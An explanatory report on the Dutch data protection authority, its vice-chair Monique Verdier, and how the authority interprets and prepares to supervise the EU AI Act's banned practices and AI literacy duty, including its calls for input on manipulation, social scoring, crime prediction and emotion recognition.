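# Monique Verdier and the Dutch data protection authority on the AI Act's banned practices and AI literacy duty

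## Who is Monique Verdier, and what can her authority do about these rules?

Monique Verdier has served as vice-chair of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the independent Dutch data protection authority, which checks whether companies and government bodies handle personal data properly. Since 2023 the AP has also coordinated Dutch supervision of algorithms and artificial intelligence, which led to its work on the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. Its list of prohibited AI practices (Article 5) and its duty to make sure staff who work with AI know enough about it (Article 4) began to apply on 2 February 2025. The AP has asked for public input on how to interpret the bans and has published guides on the duty, but as of mid-2026 it still had no power under the Act to enforce either one.

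The AP's board has a chair and two other members, one of whom the chair appoints as vice-chair, according to the rules of procedure in the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2025). Verdier was vice-chair by April 2025 and still held the title in May 2026, when Dutch News (2026), in *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP*, quoted her on the choice of Geert Potjewijd as the new chair. Potjewijd, a lawyer whose clients had included TikTok and Uber, took office on 1 August 2026, as Meijer and Brand (2026) note in *New chair of the Netherlands' DPA*. He succeeded Aleid Wolfsen, who had led the authority for ten years. Potjewijd now appoints the vice-chair, and it is unconfirmed whether Verdier has kept the title under him.

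Within the AP, a department called the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA) does the coordinating work. It publishes a report twice a year on the risks of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands. The sixth edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), covered recruitment, among other topics, where both employers and applicants are using AI much more. The DCA also ran public calls for input on the bans, in which the AP explained its reading of a rule and asked for examples and unclear points. The first, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Manipulatieve, misleidende en uitbuitende AI-systemen* (2024), appeared in September 2024, five months before the bans applied. Euronews (2024) reported that about 20 AP staff were working on AI in December of that year.

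### What Articles 4 and 5 require

Article 4 binds providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work, such as a hospital, school or municipality that uses a chatbot it bought. Both must take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff and anyone else who operates AI on their behalf have enough AI literacy, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI responsibly. What counts as enough depends on these people's training and experience, the setting, and the people the system will affect. *Aan de slag met AI-geletterdheid*, the first guide from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gives 2 February 2025 as the date by which organisations had to comply.

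Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright, whatever safeguards surround them. The AP labels the bans by their letter in the Act:

- **A:** manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm
- **B:** exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of effect
- **C:** social scoring, where a score based on behaviour or personal traits leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantage
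- **D:** predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- **E:** untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or camera footage to build facial recognition databases
- **F:** emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- **G:** sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation
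- **H:** real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public spaces, with narrow exceptions

Bans A to G cover both supplying and using such a system, while H covers only use. This list comes from the Act's original 2024 text. In April 2026, negotiators were still working on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, so the final text is worth checking for additions. The negotiations also reopened the literacy duty, and the Dutch government (2026) answered questions about it that spring.

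### When the bans became enforceable

Sources differ on when enforcement starts. In July 2025, the Dutch law firm Holla (2025) warned in *The AI Act explained* that organisations using prohibited AI, knowingly or not, might already face enforcement. Other sources give August 2025 or August 2026.

Both August dates come from Article 113, which sets when the Act's chapters start to apply. In the original text, the chapter containing the bans applied from 2 February 2025. The chapter on penalties followed on 2 August 2025, along with the obligation on each member state to designate its supervisors. The chapter on market surveillance, which contains the powers to investigate AI systems and have them corrected or taken off the market, applied only from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026.

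Article 99 of the AI Act allows a company to be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a prohibited practice. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The article sets no specific fine for failing to make staff AI literate, which leaves any penalty for that to national law.

Neither August date gave the AP power to enforce the AI Act in the Netherlands, because an EU regulation can create a fine but leave each member state to decide which authority may impose it, and the Netherlands had not yet done so. The Dutch government (2026) confirmed in a letter to parliament of 20 April 2026, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie*, that the supervisors would have their formal task and powers only once a national implementing act had taken effect. It added that everyone's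 obligations still applied during the delay, since the AI Act applies directly in every member state. A Dutch employer who ran emotion recognition on staff in 2026 was therefore breaking the law, but no Dutch authority could impose an AI Act fine for it. Because the Act applies directly, a person harmed by a banned practice can also, in principle, rely on the ban before a civil court without waiting for a supervisor.

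### What the AP can already do under the GDPR

The AP does have strong powers under an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It can intervene when an organisation processes personal data for or through an algorithm in a way that is unlawful, unfair or opaque. It has used its GDPR powers against large companies. Dutch News reports that the AP fined Uber €290 million in 2024 for transferring drivers' data to the United States, the highest fine it has imposed, and fined the company behind the taxi app Yango, which had stored data on Russian servers, €100 million.

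In the case closest to the AI Act, the AP fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million in September 2024 for building an illegal database of photos and unique biometric codes, some of them belonging to Europeans. Ban E now covers much the same conduct, but the AP was able to act without the AI Act. Sven Stevenson of the AP told Euronews that the new law would complement the GDPR in such cases. He said the AI Act is about product safety, so a Dutch decision to prohibit a system would have to be consistent with decisions in other member states.

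The GDPR covers some of the AI Act's banned practices better than others. Facial scraping, biometric sorting and crime prediction about an individual nearly always involve personal data, so the AP can usually use the GDPR against them. The Dutch government observed in its April letter that manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities often, but not always, involve personal data, and where they do not, the AP's existing powers do not apply. The GDPR also has no general duty of AI literacy, so an organisation whose staff use AI without understanding it breaks the GDPR only if it mishandles personal data as well.

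### Who is to supervise the AI Act

In June 2024 the AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, advised the government to settle the division of tasks soon and to provide budget and staff in time, as the RDI reported in *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly* (2024). Their final advice, the RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), followed on 7 November. It outlined the division of roles, tasks and powers, and was to serve as the basis for national legislation. The two supervisors also wanted to start preparing in parallel, because the AI Act was already in force and its deadlines were fixed.

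The government missed the most important of those deadlines, 2 August 2025, by which member states had to put national rules in place. The Dutch consultation on a draft act opened more than eight months later (Pinsent Masons, 2026). The government said it had chosen to accept a late act so that it could design the supervision carefully.

On 16 March 2026, a month before the draft appeared, the AP publicly urged the newly formed government to speed up implementation of the AI Act, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). It was concerned about slow progress on the design of supervision and on technical standards, and it found that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms. The bans in Article 5 apply only to AI systems, so an organisation that thinks it has none will not look for prohibited ones. The AP also turned its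 AI impact barometer, which gauges how well the country has AI risks under control, to red. According to the legal consultancy ICTRecht's *One AI Act, Multiple Supervisory Authorities*, the AP's message was that organisations were using AI more and more while clarity about rules and oversight lagged behind.

The draft implementing act, published for six weeks of consultation from 20 April 2026, would make the AP the main Dutch supervisor of the AI Act. The government says it largely followed the supervisors' advice. It kept the existing inspectorate in areas that already had one and gave most of the rest to the AP. The table shows the division in the government's letter.

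| Proposed supervisor | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| AP | The prohibited practices, most high-risk uses and the transparency duties, with exceptions for the financial sector |
| RDI | Critical infrastructure and radio equipment; central contact point for the Act |
| Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate (ILT) | Critical infrastructure, pleasure craft, cableways |
| Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) | Bans A and B at financial institutions; credit scoring, insurance pricing and transparency in finance |
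| De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank | Credit scoring, insurance pricing and transparency in finance |
| Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority (NVWA) | Toys, gas appliances, consumer machinery |
| Netherlands Labour Authority (NLA) | Professional machinery, lifts, pressure equipment |
| Health and Youth Care Inspectorate (IGJ) | Medical devices |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | High-risk AI in most courts |
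| Chair of the Council of State's administrative law division | High-risk AI in that division |

That makes ten supervisors. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*, counts eight, probably because it leaves out the two judicial officers at the bottom of the table, who supervise only courts. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

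The government had two reasons for putting the AP in charge of enforcing the bans. Practices such as manipulation can occur in any sector, including those with no supervisor of their own, and splitting enforcement among many regulators could lead them to interpret the bans differently. Financial institutions are an exception because the AFM already enforces the rules that prohibit them from misleading or exploiting consumers.

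The plan would also change the AP's internal structure. AI Act supervision would be an independent branch equal in rank to GDPR supervision, and one board member would represent it on the board and publicly. AI Act decisions would need that member's consent. This would shift considerable power to one person on a board of three, and the government's letter does not name anyone for the role.

Before any of this can happen, the bill must go through the consultation and a series of feasibility checks, then to the council of ministers, to the Council of State for advice, and to both houses of parliament. The government will send it to parliament only once it has found the money for it. By mid-2026 five parliamentary groups had submitted written questions about the plan, collected in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). The VVD asked whether the European Commission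 might start infringement proceedings over the delay. JA21 asked which powers supervisors could use in the meantime and who would take the lead when two of them had a claim to the same case. Members of the PRO group said Meta was scraping facial images on a large scale despite ban E, and asked who had the authority to step in. D66 asked whether the AP and the RDI could issue joint guidelines on interpretation, which would give the AP's reading of the bans more weight than a consultation document does.

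Several groups worried about money. The government had left open whether supervisors would receive extra funds or have to shift priorities within their existing budgets. The PRO members called it unrealistic to expect the new work to come without considerably higher costs, and the CDA asked how the AP would manage so broad a task on top of its present ones. The national budget of September 2026 then cut the AP's funding by about 5%, to €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026 (Monterie, 2026, *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*), while the authority was preparing for its largest new task since the GDPR. The human rights organisations Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom had meanwhile asked the new chair for more enforcement in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026). They argued that compliance with privacy law was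 poor and that European proposals for deregulation were putting the law itself under pressure.

### What Verdier herself has said

Verdier's quoted statements on AI are about personal data and elections. No public remark by her on the AI Act's prohibited practices, literacy duty or supervision has surfaced in Dutch or English news coverage, though she may have spoken about them in parliamentary hearings or speeches.

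On 24 April 2025 Verdier warned about Meta's plan to train AI on the posts of Instagram and Facebook users who had not objected by 27 May. She said users risked losing control of their personal data because their posts would end up in the system without their knowing what happened to them (Dutch News, *Privacy watchdog urges Instagram users about Meta's AI plans*, 2025). She raised a similar concern in September 2025, when LinkedIn announced that it would train AI on its European users' profiles and public posts unless they opted out by 3 November. "Once the data is in a model, you lose control," she said, urging users to change their settings before the deadline (Dutch News, 2025). She also objected that LinkedIn wanted data going back to 2003, which people had shared without foreseeing this use, as Pinsent Masons reported. In both cases she advised users to protect themselves. Meta and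 LinkedIn have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator takes the lead on them under the GDPR and the AP has limited room to act alone.

Her most prominent statement came on 21 October 2025, eight days before the Dutch parliamentary election. The AP had tested four chatbots, which it did not name, as voting aids. In 56% of cases they put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first, although polls gave the two only about 36% of the vote combined. "Chatbots may seem like clever tools, but as a voting aid, they consistently fail," Verdier said, as quoted in Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). One chatbot favoured the same two parties in more than 80% of cases, and some parties almost never came first, even when a user's answers matched their positions exactly, according to Security Management's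 *AP waarschuwt chatbots geven vertekend stemadvies*. Verdier worried that voters could unknowingly receive advice to vote for a party that did not suit them best, and she called this a threat to the integrity of free and fair elections. Poor voting advice alone does not breach ban A, which also requires a manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm.

In the fourth statement, from May 2026, Verdier said that Potjewijd "literally brings the outside world in" and praised his motivation to strengthen human rights and protect democracy.

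Other statements on AI by the AP's leadership came from her colleagues. Wolfsen gave the authority's warning about emotion recognition, quoted in Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*. In October 2026 Katja Mur, also a board member, warned for the AP that AI can make mistakes with serious consequences for the people concerned. A sample had shown that debt collection agencies use AI to estimate whether a debt is recoverable and to search for debtors' details online, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). A board member whose identity is unconfirmed told lawmakers that the AP feared it was not ready to enforce the AI Act, according to MLex's *Dutch capacity to enforce EU's AI Act is in doubt*.

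## What did the AP ask about manipulation, social scoring and crime prediction?

The AP started work on the bans before anyone had decided who would supervise them. On 27 September 2024 it opened its first call for input (DCA-2024-01), which covered manipulative or deceptive AI (ban A) and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities (ban B). Separate calls on emotion recognition, social scoring (ban C) and crime prediction (ban D) followed within five months.

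### How a call for input works

In its first call, the AP broke the two bans down into criteria, explained each one briefly and asked the public 14 questions. The explanations mostly followed the AI Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the legislator's intent, but the AP added its own interpretation in a few places. Citizens, public bodies, companies and other organisations had until 17 November to reply by email. They could skip questions and raise other points.

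The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said it would publish a summary and assessment of the replies. It would describe respondents in general terms, such as "a developer of AI systems", unless they wanted to be named. It could also share what it learned with other European supervisors, and the replies might help in drafting guidelines on the bans. It did not promise to adopt any respondent's interpretation. A call for input has no legal force, so a company cannot treat it as approval of a product, but it shows how the likely supervisor understands the rule.

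### The criteria for bans A and B

A system breaks ban A or ban B only if it meets every criterion of that ban. The first criterion of both is that the practice depends on an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Manipulation without AI may still be illegal, because EU consumer law prohibits unfair commercial practices that cause consumers economic or financial harm, whatever technology the trader uses.

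Ban A covers subliminal techniques, which use sounds, images or video that people cannot perceive. It also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that undermine people's free choice in ways they don't notice, or notice but cannot resist. Following the recitals, the AP added that virtual reality and brain-machine interfaces increase the scope for such control.

Ban B requires that a system exploit one of the vulnerabilities the ban lists, but it doesn't require a hidden technique. The AP's examples of vulnerable groups were children, older people, people in extreme poverty, and ethnic or religious minorities. It also asked whether any cases wrongly fell outside the ban.

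Both bans apply only to systems that aim to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect. For ban A, this means noticeably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Act does not explain what it means for ban B. The AP assumed that less distortion is enough for ban B because the system exploits a vulnerability. If the AP is right, a company whose customers are children or people in poverty could break ban B with influence too mild to break ban A.

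The AP also said that when the distortion comes from factors outside the AI system that the provider or deployer cannot influence, one can assume that they did not aim to distort behaviour and could not reasonably have foreseen it. This leaves open how much a company has to foresee when its own system has an effect the company did not intend.

The distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The AP took this to mean sufficiently serious consequences for someone's physical or psychological health or financial interests, which goes further than the economic harm covered by consumer law. The harm can affect the people whose behaviour the system distorts, other people, or a group. If a chatbot manipulated a user into attacking someone else, the victim's injuries would count.

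The recitals allow lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, if it follows medical standards, for instance with the patient's explicit consent. They also allow common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, as long as they comply with the law, so an advertiser who breaks consumer law cannot use this as a defence.

The AP published its summary of the responses on 18 December 2024. Respondents pointed out that the bans overlap with the GDPR and with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced next steps on Guidance on Manipulative, Deceptive and Exploitative AI systems* (2024). They were concerned about generative AI and dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they did not mean to make. Despite the AP's explanations, they also found it unclear what counts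 as significant harm or material distortion, and how harm to individuals differs from harm to groups. The AP planned to work with other EU authorities on guidelines to clarify these terms.

### An invented example: the debt collector

Suppose a debt collection agency uses a system that has learned, from thousands of past cases, when people in financial distress are most likely to pay. It takes into account when debtors open their messages, when their wages or benefits arrive and how they reacted to earlier demands. It sends one woman a demand late in the evening, the day before her rent is due, because frightened debtors tend to pay at once. She pays with the rent money, falls behind with her landlord and eventually loses her home.

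The system infers the best moment from data, so it very probably counts as AI. If the agency's staff had scheduled all reminders for the 25th of the month, the bans would probably not apply, however much distress the reminders caused.

A breach of ban A would be difficult to prove. The woman can see the message and knows who sent it, so it is not subliminal. But she does not know that the agency's system chose that hour because people like her tend to panic. A supervisor could call this purposefully manipulative, but would also have to show that it noticeably impaired her ability to make an informed decision. A breach would be much easier to prove if the message contained an invented deadline.

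Ban B fits better, because the system uses her economic situation. The agency could object that she was behind on her payments but not in extreme poverty, although the AP gave extreme poverty only as an example. The distortion would also be easier to establish under ban B, because the AP reads it as setting a lower bar. The agency's own records might provide the evidence. If similar debtors who received the message at a random hour usually paid their rent first, the timing probably changed what she did.

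Losing her home is significant harm, and taking out an expensive loan or becoming seriously ill from stress might be too, but paying a debt she owes is not in itself. If she has children, their losing the home also counts. The agency could reasonably defend a payday reminder as ordinary commercial practice, because it helps people pay before the money is gone. That defence is weak for a system that picks the moment when people are least able to think about their other bills. On these facts, ban B probably applies, but it is doubtful that ban A does.

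The AP has also looked at real debt collectors. Its October 2026 statement, as Nieuws.nl reported it, named wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment as risks, but did not mention the bans or the timing of messages. The AP said a human employee who can account for the outcome must always be involved in important decisions.

### Social scoring

The AP opened its call on ban C on 18 December 2024, the day it published the first summary, and accepted replies until 7 February 2025. Ban C covers scores built up over a period of time, from social behaviour or from personal characteristics that the system knows, infers or predicts. Producing such a score is not enough to break the ban. The score must also lead to unfavourable treatment of at least one of these kinds:

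- **Unrelated context:** the treatment takes place in a social context that has nothing to do with the one in which the data originated.
- **Unjustified or disproportionate treatment:** the treatment is out of proportion to the person's social behaviour or its seriousness, or has no justification.

A landlord who rejects a tenant because of a score based on her online friendships would be an example of the first. A municipality that stops someone's benefits because a model scored them low for handing in forms late would be an example of the second, even though the data came from the benefits system itself. The invented debt collector could also break ban C if it scored debtors on months of social media activity and pursued those with low scores more harshly.

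DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) reports that, in the AP's view, a system that gives some people an advantage may also be prohibited if it indirectly puts others at a disadvantage. For example, a housing system that moves tenants with high scores to the front of a waiting list moves everyone else back.

The AP asked eleven questions, and in several it requested "imaginary" examples of social scoring. Amnesty International Nederland, Bits of Freedom and the Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights NJCM (2025) objected to that word. In *Reactie Amnesty International Nederland, Bits of Freedom op de "Oproep tot input"*, dated 2 February 2024 although it answers the call of December 2024, they argued that discriminatory social scoring was already a real problem in the Netherlands. Their main claim was that automated risk profiling belongs under ban C. In their view, a profile that estimates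 how likely someone is to break a rule, without any concrete suspicion against them, is a social score.

They supported this with Dutch cases:

- **SyRI:** This government system for detecting fraud combined data on debts, water and electricity use, and family composition to find households that deviated from a supposed norm. The authorities used it five times between 2015 and 2019, and a court in The Hague found it unlawful in February 2020.
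- **Childcare benefits:** From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to predict fraud with childcare benefits. One of its criteria was being a single mother.
- **Student grants:** Between 2012 and June 2023 the education agency DUO used a risk profile to choose which students to visit at home, in order to check whether they really lived away from their parents. The profile included their type of education and the distance to their parents' address. Amnesty found that DUO's approach discriminated by race and by economic and social situation.

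The cases show real harm, but not every such profile would necessarily break ban C. DUO's profile used fixed rules, and the three organisations acknowledged that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers such systems. An agency could also argue that a home visit is just a check, not unfavourable treatment. The organisations wanted the AP to read the terms broadly and to put the burden of proof on whoever uses the system. They also warned that focusing on the AI Act might distract supervisors from algorithms that fall outside it but still discriminate, which is illegal whether or not the Act applies.

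The organisations were also concerned about authorities sharing data. About 170 municipalities and several national agencies, including the tax authority, combine data in joint projects against fraud. The organisations argued that information collected for one purpose loses its connection with the original context when another agency uses it to select people for investigation. If the AP accepted this argument, many such projects could fall under the first kind of unfavourable treatment.

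Respondents disagreed about how much the distinction between known, inferred and predicted characteristics matters. CAIDP Europe, the European branch of the research organisation Center for AI and Digital Policy, listed the ambiguity between the three terms among its main concerns and asked for concrete criteria. Amnesty and its partners thought the distinction had no legal consequences because the ban covers all three, and the text of the Act seems to support them.

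The AP published its summary of these replies in 2025. The available account is PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition*. PPC Land is a marketing news site, and its article adds its own views on advertising and wrongly says the ban began in August 2025 instead of on 2 February. Respondents cited research in which transparency made people trust the procedure more but did not reliably prevent unfair outcomes, because people relied too heavily on the scores. People with low scores risked worse treatment and struggled to recover from it. Respondents therefore wanted people to be able to challenge their scores, and independent auditors to examine the systems. They also raised discrimination through risk profiling and referred to the 2024 parliamentary inquiry into Dutch fraud policy. These concerns also apply to systems that remain legal under ban C.

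### Predicting who will offend

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' next call, *Call for input* (2025), ran from 20 February to 3 April 2025 and covered ban D, which prohibits predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Police may therefore use AI to help evaluate evidence against a suspect, but not to predict who will commit a crime from personality traits alone.

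Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom (2025), in *Reactie Amnesty International Nederland en Bits of Freedom*, proposed reasonable suspicion as the standard for what counts as an objective and verifiable fact. Under this standard, the facts would have to point to a particular person and a particular offence. Vague signals would not be enough, nor would entries in police databases about people whom nobody suspects of a crime, such as peaceful demonstrators. Otherwise, the police could record someone's lawful behaviour and later use the record as the factual basis for a risk assessment.

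The two organisations also worried that the word "solely" would let an authority have an official approve each risk score without really examining it, and then say that a human had made the assessment. They pointed to the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a risk score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the later decision depends mainly on the score. They wanted the AP to apply the same test to ban D. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because "solely" in the GDPR describes how an organisation reaches a decision, while in ban D it describes the information on which the risk assessment rests. Careful review by an official therefore does not make an assessment lawful if the only information is a personality profile.

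The organisations' examples came mostly from Dutch policing. From 2014 to 2023 the police used the RTI-Geweld instrument to estimate the risk that people already known to them would be violent. Until 2017, it gave people with certain migration backgrounds a higher score. For its Top400 list, Amsterdam treated having changed primary school at least three times as an indicator of crime. Instruments that also use someone's criminal record are harder to place under ban D, because a past conviction is more than a personality trait. The organisations replied that these records partly reflect whom the police choose to stop and which neighbourhoods they patrol, so even factual data can make the score discriminatory.

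The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2025) ends with the closing of this call, and it is unconfirmed whether the AP published a summary of the replies. The AP had also promised in its first call to ask about the other bans. It asked about emotion recognition, but no calls on facial scraping (ban E), biometric sorting (ban G) or real-time identification by law enforcement (ban H) have been found.

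### What the Commission guidelines settled

The European Commission published its guidelines on the prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The AI Act requires the Commission to write them, but they do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. They are still more useful to an organisation than the AP's calls, because they set out which practices the Commission considers prohibited and which it does not.

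On fraud detection, the guidelines moved closer to the position of the human rights organisations. According to Amnesty International Nederland and Bits of Freedom, one of the Commission's examples of a prohibited system detects tax fraud in much the same way as the Dutch childcare benefits model did. The Commission considered that it could fall under both ban C and ban D. The bans can therefore cover systems used by benefits and tax authorities as well as the police. But the Commission excluded from ban D several systems that estimate the risk of reoffending to inform decisions on pre-trial detention or early release. The two organisations responded that such systems still carry a high risk of discrimination.

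Two months after the guidelines appeared, the same organisations were still asking the AP to define objective and verifiable facts, to say when AI merely supports a human assessment, and to prevent disputes about fixed-rule systems from hindering enforcement. For bans A and B, how much harm is significant and how much influence is a material distortion still depend on the facts of each case, so the debt collector could read the guidelines and remain unsure about ban A.

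There is also no proof that the Dutch replies influenced the guidelines. Most of the material on social scoring and crime prediction came too late to do so, because the deadline for replies on ban C was three days after the guidelines came out and the call on ban D had not yet opened. The replies on bans A and B did arrive in time, and the AP had said it could share them with other supervisors. But the European Commission was also asking a wide range of stakeholders for examples of AI systems and for unclear points in its own consultation. A separate response to that consultation, Rijksoverheid's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024), appeared on the Dutch government's website on 11 December 2024, a week before the AP published its first summary. Even where the guidelines address a question that Dutch respondents raised, the Commission may have heard it from someone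 else.

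## When is emotion recognition banned, and what does the AP say about the rest?

Ban F prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Unlike bans A and B, it does not require significant harm, so an employer can break it even if nobody can show that the system hurt staff. The AP's call for input on ban F, DCA-2024-02, ran from 31 October to 17 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority guidance on use of AI systems for emotion recognition*.

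### The conditions of ban F

Most emotion recognition systems work in three steps, according to *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research centre in Washington. The system first takes in a source, such as video or a voice. It then extracts features, such as the position of the eyebrows or whether the mouth is open. Finally, it compares these with a large set of examples that people have labelled with emotions and reports the emotion that fits best.

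Like bans A and B, ban F covers only AI systems, and the system must identify or infer emotions or intentions. DataGuidance reports that the AP left physical states such as pain and fatigue outside the ban. It also left out easily visible expressions, gestures and movements, as long as nobody uses them to infer an emotion. Software that counts a shop assistant's smiles would therefore be legal under ban F unless it also infers that she is happy.

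The system must also use biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. This condition comes from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, as the text of ban F does not mention biometric data. The AP added that organisations should interpret "biometric data" in the light of the GDPR, under which data are biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition has no such requirement. A heart rate from a simple wristband rarely identifies anyone, so a system that infers anger from it could be banned under the Act's definition but not under the GDPR's.

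The last condition is that the system is used at work or in education, which the AP said includes working from home and online or distance learning. Elsewhere, the AP said, emotion recognition counts as high-risk, which means it is legal but must meet the Act's product requirements.

### What EPIC and the Dutch coalition told the AP

EPIC and a coalition of nine Dutch organisations led by Amnesty wanted a ban on emotion recognition in every setting. In its letter of 16 December, the coalition asked the AP to extend the ban to migration, border control and the fight against crime (Amnesty International, 2024). It called the technology pseudo-scientific and particularly prone to racist bias. It also cited Amnesty's research, which found that repressive governments use such technology to monitor and criminalise marginalised communities.

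Both replies relied on the same scientific evidence. A 2019 review of more than 1,000 studies by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people do not reliably express an emotion with the same facial movements, that no set of movements belongs to a single emotion, and that context and culture matter a great deal. Research by Lauren Rhue found that emotion recognition systems assigned more threatening emotions to black faces than to white ones, whatever the expression. This is serious evidence, but the two replies are not independent support because they both rely on it. The term "pseudo-scientific" also goes further than the review, which examined faces and found limited reliability.

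For voices, EPIC cited a 2019 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into an aggression detector for American schools. Its makers had trained it in a Dutch pub district, and cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. EPIC also cited exam software that prompted a black student to shine more light on her face and then denied her access. This example fits less well because the software had failed to verify her identity, which is a different task from reading emotions.

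EPIC also argued that the technology would do harm even if it worked. Employees and students can hardly refuse it, and employees have to make an effort to show the emotions the system expects. Employees with low scores may miss a promotion or lose their job. One Chinese firm labels pupils who listen attentively but get bad marks as the "falsely earnest type". This argument is the stronger of the two, because it would still hold if the technology improved.

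EPIC asked the AP to apply no exceptions for medical or safety reasons, or at least to interpret them narrowly. The AP can only do the second, because the exceptions are part of the Act and a national supervisor cannot remove them. It also cannot extend ban F to border control, which the coalition wanted. In support of a narrow reading, EPIC argued that an employer can keep tired drivers off the road by limiting driving hours or using sensors that detect swerving, without analysing anyone's emotions.

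EPIC also asked the AP to clarify the rule on visible expressions by confirming that the ban covers any system that has the effect of inferring emotions, whatever its maker calls it. Retorio, which sells AI coaching for customer service staff, says the Act does not apply because its AI is just "checking facial expressions". But the product also suggests to employees what emotion others may see in their faces. The AP's explanation already covers expressions that someone uses to infer an emotion. Retorio could still answer that it predicts how other people will see a face and makes no claim about what the employee feels.

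### The AP's summary of February 2025

The AP published its summary of the replies on 20 February 2025, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Responses and next steps call ban emotion recognition in workplace* (2025). Werner (2025) reports in *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban in Workplaces* that respondents saw emotion recognition spreading in job interviews, classrooms and customer service, and that many worried about accuracy and privacy. Some saw benefits, such as monitoring stress or adapting lessons to a student, but Werner does not say whether any of them were companies.

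Respondents also found the law unclear. They said it lacked definitions of "emotions", "intentions" and "physical states", and they could not tell whether a system that detects stress or fatigue from employees' faces was illegal. The two definitions of biometric data also confused them. Replies were due seven weeks before the Commission's guidelines came out, so Werner's claim that respondents found those guidelines too vague cannot be right as stated. The complaint was either about the Act itself or came from the AP.

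The AP left these points open. It planned to contribute to European discussions on interpretation and to work with other Dutch digital supervisors on clearer enforcement.

### Where the line falls

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) answer some of these questions with examples. Most of the cases in the table come from an overview by the law firm CMS, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. The boredom case is an inference from the Act.

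| Use of AI | Does ban F apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its agents' anger by voice | Yes | The agents are at work |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice | No | The customers are not at work |
| A camera detects that a pilot is tired | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| A camera detects that an employee is bored | Probably | Boredom is a state of mind |
| Software infers emotions from what employees write | No | Written text is not biometric data |
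| A university reads applicants' emotions during an admission test | Yes | Admission is part of education |
| An online language course reads learners' emotions | No | It is outside an education institution |

The last example limits what the AP said about online learning. The ban covers emotion recognition in a university's online lecture, but not in a language course that someone takes privately.

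The call centre cases are difficult in practice because a recording of a call contains both voices. According to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, the Commission permits the analysis of customers' voices only if the system does not also track employees' emotions. The call centre therefore needs software that can separate the two speakers and analyse only the customer's voice. Even then, a manager could rate agents by how angry their customers sounded. Ban F would probably not apply, since the system does not infer employees' emotions, but the Act treats AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk.

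According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Commission also accepts emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, as long as those responsible for HR do not receive the data and the results cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion. This could help a company such as Retorio. But the Act itself makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, so an employer who relies on the training exception takes a risk.

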